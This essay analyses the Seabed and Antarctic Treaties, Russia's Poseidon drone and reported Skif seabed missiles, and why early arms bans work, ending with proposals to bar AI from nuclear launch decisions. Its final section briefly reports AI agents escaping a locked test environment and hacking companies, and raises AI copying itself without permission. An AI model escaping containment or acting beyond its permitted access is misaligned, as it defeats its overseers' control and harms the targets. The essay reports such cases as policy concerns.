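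The case for the broader reading begins with mines. A nuclear mine on the ocean floor is unlawful, and it makes little sense for this to depend on how the mine got there. The US Navy's Mark 67 mine, a converted torpedo, travels to its position under its own power and then lies on the bottom until a ship passes. With a nuclear warhead, it would surely be a forbidden mine. A drone that travels to the bottom and stays there for months does much the same job, except that it waits for an order and can move again. The Strategist notes that mines and torpedoes are gradually becoming more alike.

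A Poseidon resting on the bottom also differs from the submarines Leonard had in mind because the weapon itself is lying on the seabed, rather than inside a ship whose crew can take it away. The 1969 draft banned "any objects with nuclear weapons," which could have described a submarine and may be why Leonard had to explain that submarines were exempt. The final treaty simply bans nuclear weapons. A defender of the narrow reading could answer that a drone is also a vehicle with a warhead inside, and that the crew is legally irrelevant if Leonard never mentioned one.

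The treaty's purpose favors the broader reading of "emplace". Its preamble describes it as a step toward keeping the arms race off the seabed, and a fleet of nuclear-armed drones parked on the ocean floor would bring the arms race there. Orca, the American missile capsule, was to lie on the bottom until a sonar signal released it. A waiting drone would serve the same purpose, and a government should not be able to avoid the ban by making the weapon self-propelled.

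The broader reading fits better when a drone's normal use includes resting on the bottom for months, because the drone would be using the seabed as a launching position. Leonard exempted submarines because the treaty dealt with uses of the seabed, so his reasoning does not exempt every underwater vehicle. But the text is unclear enough for Russia to defend the narrow reading in good faith, and no court has ruled on the question.

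The equipment used to signal the drone might violate the treaty even if the drone did not. Ordinary radio waves hardly penetrate seawater, so a drone lying at 1,000 meters would need a special low-frequency transmitter, a buoy, a cable or a sonar signal to receive commands. If the drone's owner fixed a sonar transmitter to the seabed specifically to launch nuclear drones, Article I would prohibit it as a facility for using nuclear weapons. Article I would not cover a transmitter on land or aboard a ship.

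Navies may not want to leave a nuclear weapon alone for so long. In 1969 Chalfont doubted that a government would leave nuclear weapons on the seabed without guards, frequent maintenance and extensive means of control. The United States had similar doubts about Orca, which an enemy could have captured. A drone could at least leave if something came near, but nobody could repair its reactor on the seabed. Lemmer lists the risk of accidents and whether Russia could recall a Poseidon after launch among the main open questions about the weapon.

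### Why observers could not easily tell the difference

Suppose a Norwegian survey ship finds a metal cylinder 25 meters long on the floor of the Norwegian Sea, 200 miles from land. Its size, measured by sonar, would suggest a Poseidon, but photographs would not show whether it held a nuclear warhead, a conventional one or none. A test model without a warhead would not be a nuclear weapon, so its owner could probably leave it there lawfully.

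The Norwegians would also need to know how long the drone had been there. A layer of sediment might suggest months, but a clean hull could mean that the drone had arrived that morning or that the current was strong. If they came back a week later and found it still there, it might have stayed all week or left and returned. If it had left, they would have lost their best evidence, which could not have happened with a missile capsule or a dock.

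A drone's owner could also exploit the treaty's slow consultation procedure. Russia could say that the object was a training model that had stopped because of a fault, then order the drone away while diplomats arranged a meeting. Norway would have no right to open it. Argentina's delegate argued in 1969 that Leonard had ruled out access only to lawful installations, so other countries would have a right of access after a violation (Conference of the Committee on Disarmament, *Final Verbatim Record of the Four Hundred and Forty-Fifth Meeting*, 1969). But an observer would often need to look inside the drone to prove that there had been a violation.

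Leonard had expected construction work to reveal a nuclear base. A drone that swims to its position needs no construction, so there might be nothing to see except the drone. The rumored seabed version would be easier to detect, because a special ship would have to lower it and later retrieve it. Foreign navies could follow the *Akademik Aleksandrov* and search wherever it stopped. But a suspicious stop would prove little, since Russia uses such ships for other secret work on the ocean floor.

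Intelligence, such as an intercepted order or a stolen manual, could sometimes show that a navy planned to leave its drones on the seabed for months. The government that obtained it would then have to decide whether making the accusation was worth revealing how it knew. Outsiders are much more likely to learn about such a deployment from a spy or a defector than from the observation the treaty provides for.

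### How the parties could settle the question

The parties could amend the treaty or agree on what its present words mean. A majority (48 states, if the treaty has 94 parties) could adopt an amendment on drones over Russia's objection, but Russia could decline to accept it and continue as before.

An agreed interpretation would be quicker, because governments would not have to ratify a new text. Under the Vienna Convention, anyone interpreting a treaty must take into account a later agreement among the parties about its meaning. The interpretation would have little effect on Poseidon without Russia's agreement. A review conference would be the natural place to adopt it, though the parties have not held one since 1989. In 1977 they agreed that they could consult through temporary groups of experts, so a few governments could start work on the wording before a conference.

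The interpretation of "emplace" would have to cover a waiting drone without covering a crewed submarine. It might provide that a nuclear-armed vehicle without a crew counts as emplaced if it spends more than 24 hours in any 30 days resting on the seabed or moored to it, even if it can propel itself. Long waits would then be unlawful, but a drone could still keep moving or rest for an hour. Counting the total time over 30 days would stop an owner from restarting the clock by having the drone rise a few meters every day.

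The wording would also need to preserve the stricter existing rules for nuclear mines, docks and crawling vehicles, which are unlawful from the first minute and should not be allowed even a day on the seabed. A drone that broke down on the bottom would need an exception, perhaps on condition that its owner promptly told the other parties where it was and recovered it. Other countries would have good reason to want its location even apart from arms control, because the wreck might contain a reactor and a warhead.

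A drone could avoid the rule by hovering just above the seabed. The parties could extend the ban to the lowest 50 meters of water, but the naval powers would probably refuse, since they have always protected their freedom to move weapons through the sea. A rule limited to the seabed would still have some value, because hovering for months would use power and might make noise. A navy that wanted its drones to lie silent would lose the best place to hide them.

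A time limit would be difficult to enforce without more information from owners. The parties could require a government to say, within ten days of being asked, whether it owned an object, when the object had arrived and whether it carried a nuclear weapon. This would be a new duty rather than an interpretation of "emplace," so it would need an amendment or a separate agreement.

Russia has little reason to accept any of this while it is still developing Poseidon, and no other agreement offers much to bargain with. New START covered long-range missiles and bombers but not nuclear torpedoes, and it expired in February 2026. A new interpretation of the Seabed Treaty could not bind North Korea unless it joined, which any state may do at any time, but North Korea has shown no interest. The United States and other parties could still state publicly that they regard a long wait on the seabed as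 emplacement. Russia could reject the statement, but it could not then claim that nobody had challenged its view, as the British government could about crawlers in 1977.

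## The reported Russian project to station missiles on the seabed

On May 21, 2026, the German public broadcasters WDR and NDR reported that Russia had probably been working for years on ballistic missiles that would sit in containers on the ocean floor. The idea resembles Orca, the American capsule of the 1960s. Such a missile would clearly count as "emplaced," because it could not move away on its own. The reporters did not establish that any missile is on the seabed, and Russia could lawfully put one there if the site were close enough to its own coast.

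### What the German broadcasters reported

The broadcasters call the project "Skythen," German for the Scythians, ancient nomads of the steppe (Skif in Russian). Their reporters spent several months going through satellite pictures, old documents and Russian research databases, and interviewed officers and outside specialists, according to Fakti's *The secret Russian project Scythia* (2026). They also drew on unnamed NATO intelligence sources.

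Those sources date the start of the project to the late 1990s. They believe Russia intends to put nuclear missiles in shafts or containers several hundred meters down, where they could stay for a long time before being launched remotely. The missile, also called Skif, is a modified Sineva, which Russian submarines already carry. Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s secret “Skythen” project would station nuclear missiles on seabed* (2026) gives a range of up to several thousand kilometers and says the first tests reportedly took place several years ago. Berlin is about 2,000 kilometers from the White Sea and Washington about 7,300, so "several thousand" could mean that the missile can reach only Europe or also the United States.

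NATO sources think the crew of the *Zvezdochka* lowers the missiles into place, possibly with help from a special submarine, the *Sarov*. The *Zvezdochka* is a 96-meter ship from Severodvinsk, a shipbuilding city on the White Sea, and has cranes and ramps for moving heavy equipment at sea, even in ice.

Neither NATO nor the Russian Defense Ministry would comment, and the Russian embassy in Berlin said it had no information, according to bb.lv's *NATO Suspects Russia May Be Placing Nuclear Missiles on the Ocean Floor* (2026).

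### What remains unproved

The most specific claims, about the missile and the purpose of the ships, come from the unnamed NATO sources. Press accounts of the investigation mention no photograph of a container on the seabed and give no location or number of missiles. Fakti says it is uncertain whether Russia has deployed anything or even finished the design.

Work on Poseidon, the nuclear-powered drone, could explain the two vessels' activity. Covert Shores' *Russian Poseidon Intercontinental Nuclear-Powered Nuclear-Armed Autonomous Torpedo* tracks both using years of satellite images and Russian forum posts. The *Sarov* has a weapons bay much larger than ordinary torpedoes need, and the *Zvezdochka*, which normally ties up beside it, has carried a Poseidon test model. A satellite picture of either vessel loading a large cylinder would therefore be weak evidence of a separate missile project.

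The name "Skif" adds to the confusion. In May 2013 a Russian television report said that Skif could wait on the seabed and strike targets on land and at sea, and its pictures suggested a ballistic missile. Two years later someone posted a photograph of a Poseidon test model under the file name "Skif," and some analysts use the name for the rumored seabed version of Poseidon. NATO calls the Sineva's missile family "Skiff." A mention of Skif in a Russian document or an intercepted message could therefore refer to more than one weapon.

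There is some evidence that Russia has experimented with a seabed launcher for Poseidon. A Russian video from June 2019 showed a large object on the deck of the *Akademik Aleksandrov*, a newer ship that may replace the *Zvezdochka*. Covert Shores' *Pr.20183 Akademik Aleksandrov connected to Poseidon/Skif project* suggests that the object simulated a launch tube. The ship carried it out of port and back. Firing Poseidon from the seabed might require a ship that could lift its tube, which firing it from a submarine would not.

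The most direct Russian statement is from November 2017, when Viktor Bondarev, a senator who had commanded the Aerospace Forces, included "Skif bottom missiles" in a list of weapons in the Russian arsenal. The list is unreliable because it also included the Sarmat, a long-range missile whose first ejection tests were still to come, according to *Hypersonic and bottom-based missiles make part of Russian troops’ arsenal* (2017) by TASS, Russia's state news agency. Russia was testing the Sarmat again in May 2026. TASS described Skif more cautiously, as experimental work on a container that could launch ballistic missiles from a great depth.

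Later Russian descriptions don't match the German report. In November 2025 the popular technology site www1.ru (2025) quoted a military commentator, Sergei Marzhetsky, who gave Skif a range of 300 kilometers and a launch depth of up to 50 meters. The depths might be compatible if the container floats upward before the missile leaves it, as Orca would have done, but a modified Sineva should fly many times farther than 300 kilometers.

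Russian engineers probably worked on a seabed launcher, since Russian and NATO sources both describe one, but the evidence does not show that the navy has a working weapon. Russia may also benefit from the uncertainty, because a rumor about missiles that nobody can find can cause fear at almost no expense. The historian Matthias Uhl told German television that Russia's new "superweapons" matter more for the fear they cause abroad than for their military use.

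### Where such a missile would be lawful

The Seabed Treaty's coastal exception ends 12 miles from shore, but people often use "Russian waters" for everything up to 200 miles out, where Russia controls fishing and drilling. The broadcasters therefore oversimplified when they said the project concerned Russian waters, which the treaty does not cover. *Rusi žele nuklearne rakete na dnu mora* (Sulimanec, 2026), an interview with the German naval officer Helge Adrians, is no more precise, and places the containers in "areas of the Russian Arctic."

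The White Sea is the safest location for Russia, both legally and physically. Russia treats the whole sea as internal waters, landward of the baseline, so by its reading the treaty allows Russian missiles anywhere in it. A government that rejected this claim would measure 12 miles from the shore instead, which would leave a large area in the middle where the ban applies.

Russia has a good answer to that objection, because it has long claimed the White Sea on historic grounds. The 1958 convention that the treaty uses for its measurements normally lets a country close off a bay only with a line of 24 miles or less, and the mouth of the White Sea is wider. But the convention exempts "historic" bays from this limit, and Article IV of the Seabed Treaty leaves such claims unchanged. However, the White Sea is at most about 350 meters deep, so few parts of it match the reported depth of several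 hundred meters.

On its open Arctic coast, Russia is allowed to put nuclear missiles on the seabed up to 12 miles out, because Article I exempts the coastal state. A dispute there would be about where the 12 miles begin. Russia draws straight baselines across several straits between its Arctic islands and the mainland, and the United States has objected to them. Russia could therefore consider a missile container in the middle of a wide strait to be in its internal waters, while the United States considered it beyond the coastal zone.

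Beyond the coastal zone, a container built for a nuclear missile would break the treaty even when empty, as would a purpose-built dock for Poseidons. Russia's rights over the continental shelf would not make the container lawful. For example, Russia alone may drill for oil 30 miles off the Arctic islands of Novaya Zemlya, but a missile container there would still be unlawful.

The ban also covers structures for testing these weapons. If Russia placed a purpose-built Skif launcher on the seabed beyond 12 miles for one of the reported tests, it broke the treaty even if the missile carried no warhead. None of the press accounts gives the location of a test.

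The missile's range affects its legality in practice. A Skif that flies several thousand kilometers could threaten Europe from a lawful site near the Russian coast, but one with a range of 300 kilometers could reach the United States only from close by. Marzhetsky suggested that Russia put short-range missiles near an enemy's coast, but did not mention that Russia has promised not to.

### What a worried government could do

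If the Norwegian navy found a container 30 miles off Novaya Zemlya, Norway could watch it, demand consultations and notify the other parties. Russia could still refuse an inspection and veto any enforcement by the Security Council. Within 12 miles of the Russian coast, the treaty would not give Norway a right to watch.

Intelligence reports alone might not oblige Russia to consult. In the text published by NTI, Article III requires consultation when doubts remain "after such observation," meaning observation of another party's activities on the seabed beyond the coastal zone. A satellite photograph of the *Zvezdochka* in port is not such an observation. Russia could argue that Norway had not first observed any activity there, and that Russia had no duty to answer questions about a project in its own coastal zone.

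Norway could still ask Russia to promise publicly to keep any Skif missiles within 12 miles of its coast. Russia would have no duty to reply, and could not prove that it had kept the promise without revealing where the missiles were. But if Russia refused to make the promise, that would be a reason to search farther out.

The accounts published in the first days after the German report mention no request for consultations, though a government could have made one privately. The public learned of the allegation from journalists, not from a notice to the treaty's parties.

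Governments can also expose Russian activity without using the treaty. According to High North News, anonymous Western officials told Reuters that Norway, Britain and the United States had exposed and thwarted an exercise with a new weapon near the Norwegian islands of Svalbard. The unit involved was the Main Directorate for Deep-Sea Research, known as GUGI, which also operates the *Zvezdochka*. No public information connects that weapon with Skif. Norway has also eased restrictions on allied aircraft that track Russian submarines from the Kola Peninsula, which should make it easier to follow GUGI's ships.

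### Why the seabed might appeal now

American missile defense is one reason for Russia to reconsider putting missiles on the seabed. In 1972, the year after the Seabed Treaty opened for signature, the superpowers agreed to limit their defenses against each other's missiles. The United States left that agreement in 2002 and is now developing Golden Dome, a defense system with interceptors in space. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) reports that Russian leaders have long believed American missile defenses could one day undermine their ability to retaliate.

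Marzhetsky exaggerated in arguing that Golden Dome could hardly stop a missile launched from the seabed. Once a Skif left the water, satellites could detect its exhaust and interceptors could attack it like any other ballistic missile. Hiding the launcher would instead help more missiles survive an American first strike. A defense that could stop 20 surviving missiles might fail against 100.

The other reason is to save money. Adrians, a visiting researcher at a Berlin policy institute, told the broadcasters that Russia could do without some of its submarines and crews. For comparison, the US Navy is spending about $125 billion on 12 new missile submarines, according to The Maritime Executive's *Russia May Have Revived the Idea of a Seabed Ballistic Missile Launcher* (2026). Each will carry 16 missiles, so the submarines cost about $650 million per missile before crew costs. The article puts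 Orca at about a tenth of the cost of a submarine-based missile, including long-term running costs, and notes that Russia cut its defense budget early in 2026 while still fighting in Ukraine.

The figure for Orca is somewhat doubtful. General Dynamics only test-launched a quarter-size model, so nobody knows what the full system would have cost, and the Pentagon believed in 1968 that most fixed systems at sea would cost more than submarines. Russian shipyards and sailors are also cheaper than American ones, which reduces the possible saving.

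Russia now has much more experience with equipment on the ocean floor than the Soviet Union had in 1971. ICIJ's *Russia secretly acquired Western technology to protect its nuclear submarine fleet* describes Harmony, a network of seabed sensors in the Barents Sea. The article is part of another investigation led by WDR, NDR and the newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung*. A company in Cyprus with hidden links to a Russian defense contractor spent more than $50 million on sonars, underwater robots, fiber-optic cables and other equipment for the network. The Seabed Treaty does not restrict these sensors, which could warn Russia if a foreign submarine approached a missile container. Similar cables could carry a launch order.

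### Why it may still be a poor choice

A cable could carry orders to the missile, but an enemy could cut it or follow it to the missile. Without a cable, Russia would need another reliable way to send orders through hundreds of meters of water. Adrians also listed ocean currents, silt filling the shafts and the supply of power as technical difficulties. The Sineva burns toxic liquid fuel, and a leak in an unattended container could go unnoticed. As with Orca, any check on the missile could give away its position.

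Installing the missiles could also reveal their location. Covert Shores points out that surface ships could handle such heavy weapons more easily than submarines but might reveal the launch sites. NATO is already watching the *Zvezdochka*, and even Marzhetsky admitted that the *Sarov*, a diesel-electric submarine with limited endurance, would attract close attention off the American coast.

The missiles would be easier to find if Russia kept them in the lawful coastal zone, within 12 miles of shore. Much of the seabed in that zone off Siberia is less than 50 meters deep, so if the reported depths are right, Russia could use only the deeper stretches. Foreign survey ships could not legally search there without permission, but submarines could try in secret, and the legal limits would hardly matter in wartime.

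Russia also does not seem to be replacing its submarines with anything cheaper. It has been building new ones to replace its older missile boats, and The Barents Observer's *Putin's favorite submarine returns to service, fueling Arctic nuclear buildup* describes another submarine rejoining the fleet. Since New START expired, no treaty has limited how many warheads Russia can deploy, so it could add seabed missiles without giving up any on submarines. If it did, Skif would add to its costs.

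## How much of the restraint the treaties explain

Before the reports about Skif, there was little sign that any party to the Seabed Treaty seriously wanted nuclear weapons on the ocean floor. No published inspection report describes a missile base in Antarctica. This record alone doesn't show that the treaties worked, because governments may have stayed out for unrelated reasons. Judging what the treaties contributed requires estimating what states would have done without them.

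### The selection problem

In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) respond to scholars who had found that states usually keep their treaties without any threat of punishment. They describe a school board member who wants to know whether budget cuts have hurt school orchestras. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where orchestras rehearse 75 percent less than before, and fifteen in a district that made no cuts. The orchestras make about the same number of mistakes, so she concludes that rehearsals are useless, although her district's orchestras may have switched to easier music.

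Governments also seldom spend years negotiating a promise they expect to break, so a good record of compliance may mean only that a treaty required little. Downs and colleagues define a treaty's "depth" as how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. In their model of two countries with tariffs of 100 percent, the threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to sustain a 5 percent cut, but even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent. A treaty that every party keeps without enforcement is therefore probably shallow.

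Early bans may explain little of the restraint that follows them, because states sign them when they have least to lose. The Pentagon had no plans for seabed weapons, and Gerard Smith recommended the subject because it looked negotiable. When the superpowers presented their joint draft of the seabed treaty in 1969, TIME wrote that it was hardly as important as the partial test ban or the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

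In her 2026 book *Enemies in Agreement*, the political scientist Jane Vaynman counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713. Without taking sides, she describes a skeptical school of thought that says such agreements either reflect what powerful states already want or serve secondary diplomatic goals. The Seabed Treaty is one of the better examples supporting this view.

### What states did where the bans do not apply

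Researchers often try to measure a treaty's effect by comparing its members with states that did not join. There is no public evidence that France or any other nuclear-armed country outside the Seabed Treaty put a nuclear weapon on the ocean floor. The political scientist Beth Simmons warns that comparing members with outsiders can underestimate a treaty's influence, because outsiders may adopt its norms too. France may also have kept nuclear weapons off the seabed partly because its rivals did.

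The treaty's coastal exception offers a better comparison. Since 1972 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union or Russia could lawfully have put nuclear weapons on the seabed within 12 miles of their own shores, but before Skif none of them appears to have tried. If the treaty had been holding back a strong demand for seabed weapons, at least one of them would probably have tried to place some there, even though much of the coastal zone is shallow and easier for an enemy to search than the deep ocean.

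Low demand therefore explains most of the restraint on the seabed. The treaty counted against Orca in 1980, but Orca would probably have lost to missile submarines even without it.

Low demand also explains much of the restraint in Antarctica. A missile base there would have been expensive to supply, and submarines soon offered a better way to launch missiles. The superpowers probably would not have built one even without a treaty.

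Other parts of the Antarctic bargain were deeper in the sense that Downs and colleagues use. The United States gave up a territorial claim it had been preparing to announce, which the Soviet Union would probably have answered. It also cleaned up after the McMurdo reactor. The Navy probably would not have dug up thousands of tons of Antarctic soil in the 1970s without a ban on leaving radioactive waste there.

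### The dispute on the Antarctic Peninsula

The treaty's clearest effect was on the dispute between Britain and Argentina, over which Britain had sent frigates to Hope Bay and Deception Island. The two countries remained at odds after 1959. In 1976 Argentina set up a station on Southern Thule, an uninhabited island that Britain also claimed, less than 50 miles north of the Antarctic Treaty area. In 1982 they fought a war over the Falklands, which spread to South Georgia and ended with Britain removing the Argentines from Southern Thule. The Falklands, South Georgia and Southern Thule all lie outside the treaty area, and neither side attacked the other's stations inside it, although both claimed the land under them.

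The Falklands War alone is weak evidence that the treaty kept fighting out of Antarctica. The Falklands were inhabited, and the fighting took place from April to June, when ice and darkness make Antarctic operations very difficult. Southern Thule is stronger evidence because it had no more people or obvious military value than Deception Island.

Argentina went on making gestures south of 60° too. In 1978 it arranged for a baby to be born at its Hope Bay station to strengthen its claim. But Article IV meant that Britain did not have to respond, and it sent no frigate. Werner, Cavalcanti and Aguas (2025) point out in *Antarctica as a Model for Global Peace* that Argentina and Chile, which also have rival claims on the peninsula, have run a joint Antarctic naval patrol for nearly three decades. The Antarctic Treaty explains only part of this cooperation, since the two countries settled their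 most dangerous border dispute in a separate treaty in 1984.

### Fear that a rival will move first

In the skeptical argument, a state's wish to arm is fixed, but it may depend on what the state expects its rivals to do. Suppose two states would both prefer an unarmed Antarctica, but each would build a base if it expected the other to build one. Each state gets 3 points if both stay out, 2 if it builds alone, 1 if both build, and 0 if only its rival builds. If the chance that the rival stays out is *p*, then staying out is worth 3*p* on average and building is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or *p* + 1. Staying out is better only if *p* is more than one half.

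Neither government in this example wants to cheat, but both will build if they become pessimistic enough. A treaty with inspectors might raise *p* from 40 to 80 percent and so prevent an arms race without any punishment. Compliance would look effortless, even though the treaty had mattered a great deal. Downs and colleagues accept that such problems need little enforcement, but they doubt that many important ones are of this kind. They think states are usually tempted to cheat even when they expect others to comply.

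American officials had this fear about Antarctica in the late 1950s, and less of it about the seabed ten years later. The treaties probably had a small effect of this kind in Antarctica and a smaller one on the seabed.

A ban also makes it politically harder for a government to change its mind. A defense ministry that wants seabed missiles has to persuade the country's diplomats and allies to accept a public withdrawal, and explain which extraordinary events require it. That might stop a marginal project, but not one the government considered vital. The United States, for example, left the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty in 2002 because it wanted missile defenses.

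*The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer 2018) argues that successful agreements have served several purposes at once. Its examples include the ABM Treaty, which some supporters wanted for disarmament, some for stability and others for an advantage over the Soviet Union. An agreement with several kinds of supporters can survive losing one of them. Claimants, scientists and arms controllers all support the Antarctic Treaty, while the Seabed Treaty has hardly any supporters except arms controllers.

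### Why Antarctica has inspectors and the seabed does not

Coe and Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019) that the main obstacle to arms control is a trade-off between transparency and security. Inspections that reassure one side can also expose the other side's secrets. Iraq obstructed inspectors in the 1990s even after suspending its weapons programs, because some of the sites they wanted to enter held information about how Saddam Hussein protected himself from a coup. The great powers limited battleships in 1922 without inspections, since spies and newspapers could follow the construction of such large ships.

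In their model, one state may secretly try to arm while another watches for signs of it. If one ignores the discounting of future gains, an agreement without inspectors can hold when

(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × *S* ≥ λ*G* − *k*

λ is the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds in a given period, τ is the chance that the other side detects an unsuccessful attempt, and *k* is the cost of trying. *G* is what a state gains by cheating successfully, compared with having no deal, and *S* is what the two sides together save by having one. The left side is the reward a cheating state can expect to lose, and the right side is the temptation to cheat. Successful cheating also ends the reward, because in the model a state with a new weapon reveals it to gain leverage.

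Suppose λ is 10 percent, *k* is 1 and *S* is 10. If *G* is 100, the other side must detect about 89 percent of attempts for the deal to hold. If *G* is only 20, the deal holds even if the other side detects none. Weak monitoring is therefore enough when a weapon is worth little. If *G* is so small that arming is not worth its cost, nobody arms and no deal is needed, which Coe and Vaynman set aside as an "uninteresting case." A skeptic would say the seabed fits that case, although the Joint Chiefs' resistance suggests that a few officials placed some value on the option of putting weapons there.

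The model also helps explain an advantage of closing off a place rather than abolishing a weapon. Coe and Vaynman point out that a limit of zero nuclear weapons needs closer monitoring than a limit of a hundred, because a cheat's first few weapons would greatly change the balance of power. The Seabed Treaty sets a limit of zero on the ocean floor, but the superpowers kept thousands of warheads elsewhere, so one hidden capsule would have added very little to either arsenal.

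When the parties cannot verify compliance from outside, they need inspectors, and their willingness to accept them depends on what else the inspectors might see. Antarctic stations held few military secrets, so even the Soviet Union could open them. The United States refused inspection on the seabed, although it was the more open superpower. It backed away again in the 1980s, when American officials proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections for missiles in Europe and then realized they could not accept Soviet inspectors in their own factories.

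Vaynman's later book offers another explanation for different levels of monitoring. States that already expect each other to cooperate sign lightly monitored agreements when they become less sure of it. States that expect each other to cheat risk an agreement only with strict monitoring. The superpowers were on better terms by 1971 than in the 1950s, so this explanation fits both treaties. But it does not explain why the superpowers took opposite sides over inspecting the seabed, so secrecy is the better explanation here.

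### Telling weapons from civilian equipment

Vaynman and Volpe (2023) studied 24 military technologies in *Dual Use Deception*, nearly all of which have civilian versions. They asked how easily an observer can tell the military version from the civilian one, and how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. If the two versions look alike, verifying an agreement requires closer inspection, and if the technology is also widely used, inspectors may learn about much more than the weapons under discussion. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination a "dead zone" for arms control and found almost no agreements in it. The main exception, the Biological Weapons Convention, has serious verification problems.

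A technology can move into the dead zone, as satellites did in the 1970s. Until about 1970 they did a few specialized jobs, and American intelligence could usually tell what a Soviet one was for. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 did not provide for inspecting them. During the 1970s satellites became more versatile, and armies and companies came to depend on them. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons then failed between 1978 and 1989. Soviet negotiators kept asking to include the American Space Shuttle, which could in principle have interfered with a satellite as easily as repaired one. The collapse of superpower relations after 1979 also hurt the talks, but Vaynman and Volpe show that they had already stalled over this problem.

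This is a good reply to the complaint that early bans are too easy. States may find a ban easy because nobody wants the weapon yet, but also because they can still tell it from other equipment. If they wait until a ban would require them to give something up, they may no longer be able to check compliance. Diplomats negotiating a seabed treaty today would have to deal with nuclear drones from the start, which negotiators in 1969 did not.

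Vaynman and Volpe left communications equipment out of their study because it is not a weapon, but their reasoning applies well to the satellite antennas at Antarctic stations. These antennas can serve both civilian and military purposes, whereas a missile silo has few civilian uses.

### Six conditions for an early ban

This research and the history of the two treaties suggest six conditions that make it easier to close off a place in advance:

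- Weapons there have little military value at the time, so states give up little and can accept imperfect monitoring.
- States can do the same military job somewhere else.
- Everyone can see where the ban begins.
- Other states can detect any violation large enough to matter, without exposing too many of the host's other secrets.
- Few states are capable of breaking the ban, which leaves fewer governments to persuade and to watch.
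- The treaty gives its parties some other benefit that they would lose if it collapsed.

The list of six conditions also has a selection problem, because it comes mostly from two bans that states signed and, as far as anyone can tell, have kept. Failed attempts to limit other weapons give the list some support. Attempts to limit anti-satellite weapons did not meet the condition on detection, and attempts to limit bombers between the world wars did not meet the conditions on detection and military value. The United States ruled out limits on military aircraft in that period because nobody could say where the civilian industry ended. But nobody has tested all six conditions on a large number of cases.

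The table scores each treaty for the year it was signed or opened for signature, and for 2026. "Strong" means the condition clearly favors the ban. The scores are rough, and adding them up would be misleading because some conditions matter more than others.

| Condition | Antarctica, 1959 | Antarctica, 2026 | Seabed, 1971 | Seabed, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low military value | Strong | Partial | Strong | Partial |
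| Substitute elsewhere | Strong | Strong | Strong | Strong |
| Visible boundary | Strong | Strong | Partial | Weak |
| Detectable violations | Strong | Partial | Partial | Partial for containers, weak for drones |
| Few capable states | Strong | Partial | Strong | Partial |
| Side benefit | Strong | Strong | Partial | Weak |

Satellite antennas in Antarctica have lowered the scores for both military value and detection. More countries can also operate there now than in 1959. Inspectors have not kept up, and Werner and colleagues complain in their book that governments lack the resources to monitor compliance properly.

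The side benefit in Antarctica is still strong, despite quarrels at recent meetings. China and Russia blocked new marine reserves in 2025, the ninth consecutive failure according to the same book, and such failures make the system less rewarding for governments that care about conservation. But if the treaty collapsed, Argentina, Britain and Chile would have to start defending their overlapping claims again, and none of them has shown any wish to do so.

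The seabed ban was weaker from the beginning. Its boundary was already in doubt in 1969 because Moscow claimed several seas as its own, including the East Siberian Sea and the Gulf of Riga, according to TIME. Drones have added a vertical boundary just above the ocean floor, which they can cross at any time. More states are now capable as well. TIME reported complaints that only the superpowers could afford to search the ocean floor, but oil companies now do it routinely. The ability to search there helps observers find a fixed container, but it also helps anyone who wants to install one.

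The side benefits of the seabed ban were mostly diplomatic and did not last long. The treaty settled no territorial dispute and pays for no research, and its parties no longer meet. If a nuclear power withdrew now, the others would lose little besides the ban.

The seabed's best protection is still the missile submarine, because navies can put the same weapons there to better effect. Russia's Skif missile may show whether the treaty also makes a difference. If Russia deploys Skif and keeps it within 12 miles of shore, even where deeper water farther out would hide it better, the treaty may have affected where Russia put its weapons. But Russia might also keep the missiles close to shore to guard them, so outsiders would need to know why it chose the site.

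## Which parts of AI could be closed off in advance

Armed forces already use AI, so it is too late for non-armament to cover the technology as a whole. In early 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused to lift its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons from a $200 million contract with the US Department of War, according to the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. By then the dispute was about how far military use should go. A ban in advance is possible only for uses nobody has adopted or systems nobody has built.

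The Global Call is a campaign by two nonprofits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society. It asks governments to agree on red lines, meaning uses or behaviors of AI that are never allowed. Some of its examples are already happening, such as AI finding unknown software flaws faster than programmers can fix them. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, write that an Anthropic model had found thousands of such flaws by April 2026. They also describe a Chinese state-sponsored group that used Claude to carry out 80 to 90 percent of an espionage campaign in 2025. Governments can still restrict such uses, but they would be taking away a capability that people already have.

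Another example is AI that copies or improves itself without human permission. This may not stay hypothetical for long. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

Better candidates for an early ban are AI authority over nuclear launch, systems beyond an agreed level of capability, and superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks.

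### Keeping AI out of nuclear launch decisions

The narrowest proposal would ban governments from letting an AI system decide whether to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control that decision. Their statement provided for no inspections or penalties, and the other seven nuclear-armed states were not part of it. The Global Call suggests a ban that would also cover other critical decisions in nuclear command and control.

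No government is known to have handed the decision to launch nuclear weapons to a machine. The Soviet Union came closest in the 1980s with Perimeter, a system that could pass launch authority to a few officers in a bunker if the country's leaders were dead. Those officers reportedly still had to act for a launch to happen.

Arms control specialists support closing off parts of AI in advance. In April 2026 more than 100 people from governments, universities and the AI industry met in California to discuss AI and weapons of mass destruction. The organizers then published seven principles, including that decisions to use nuclear weapons must remain under meaningful human control. *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (Shaw, Herzog and Potter, 2026) describes the aim as restraint before a technology arrives in an already militarized form, which is close to non-armament. Diplomats have made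 less progress. The 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without an agreed document, and negotiators had removed every mention of AI from the draft.

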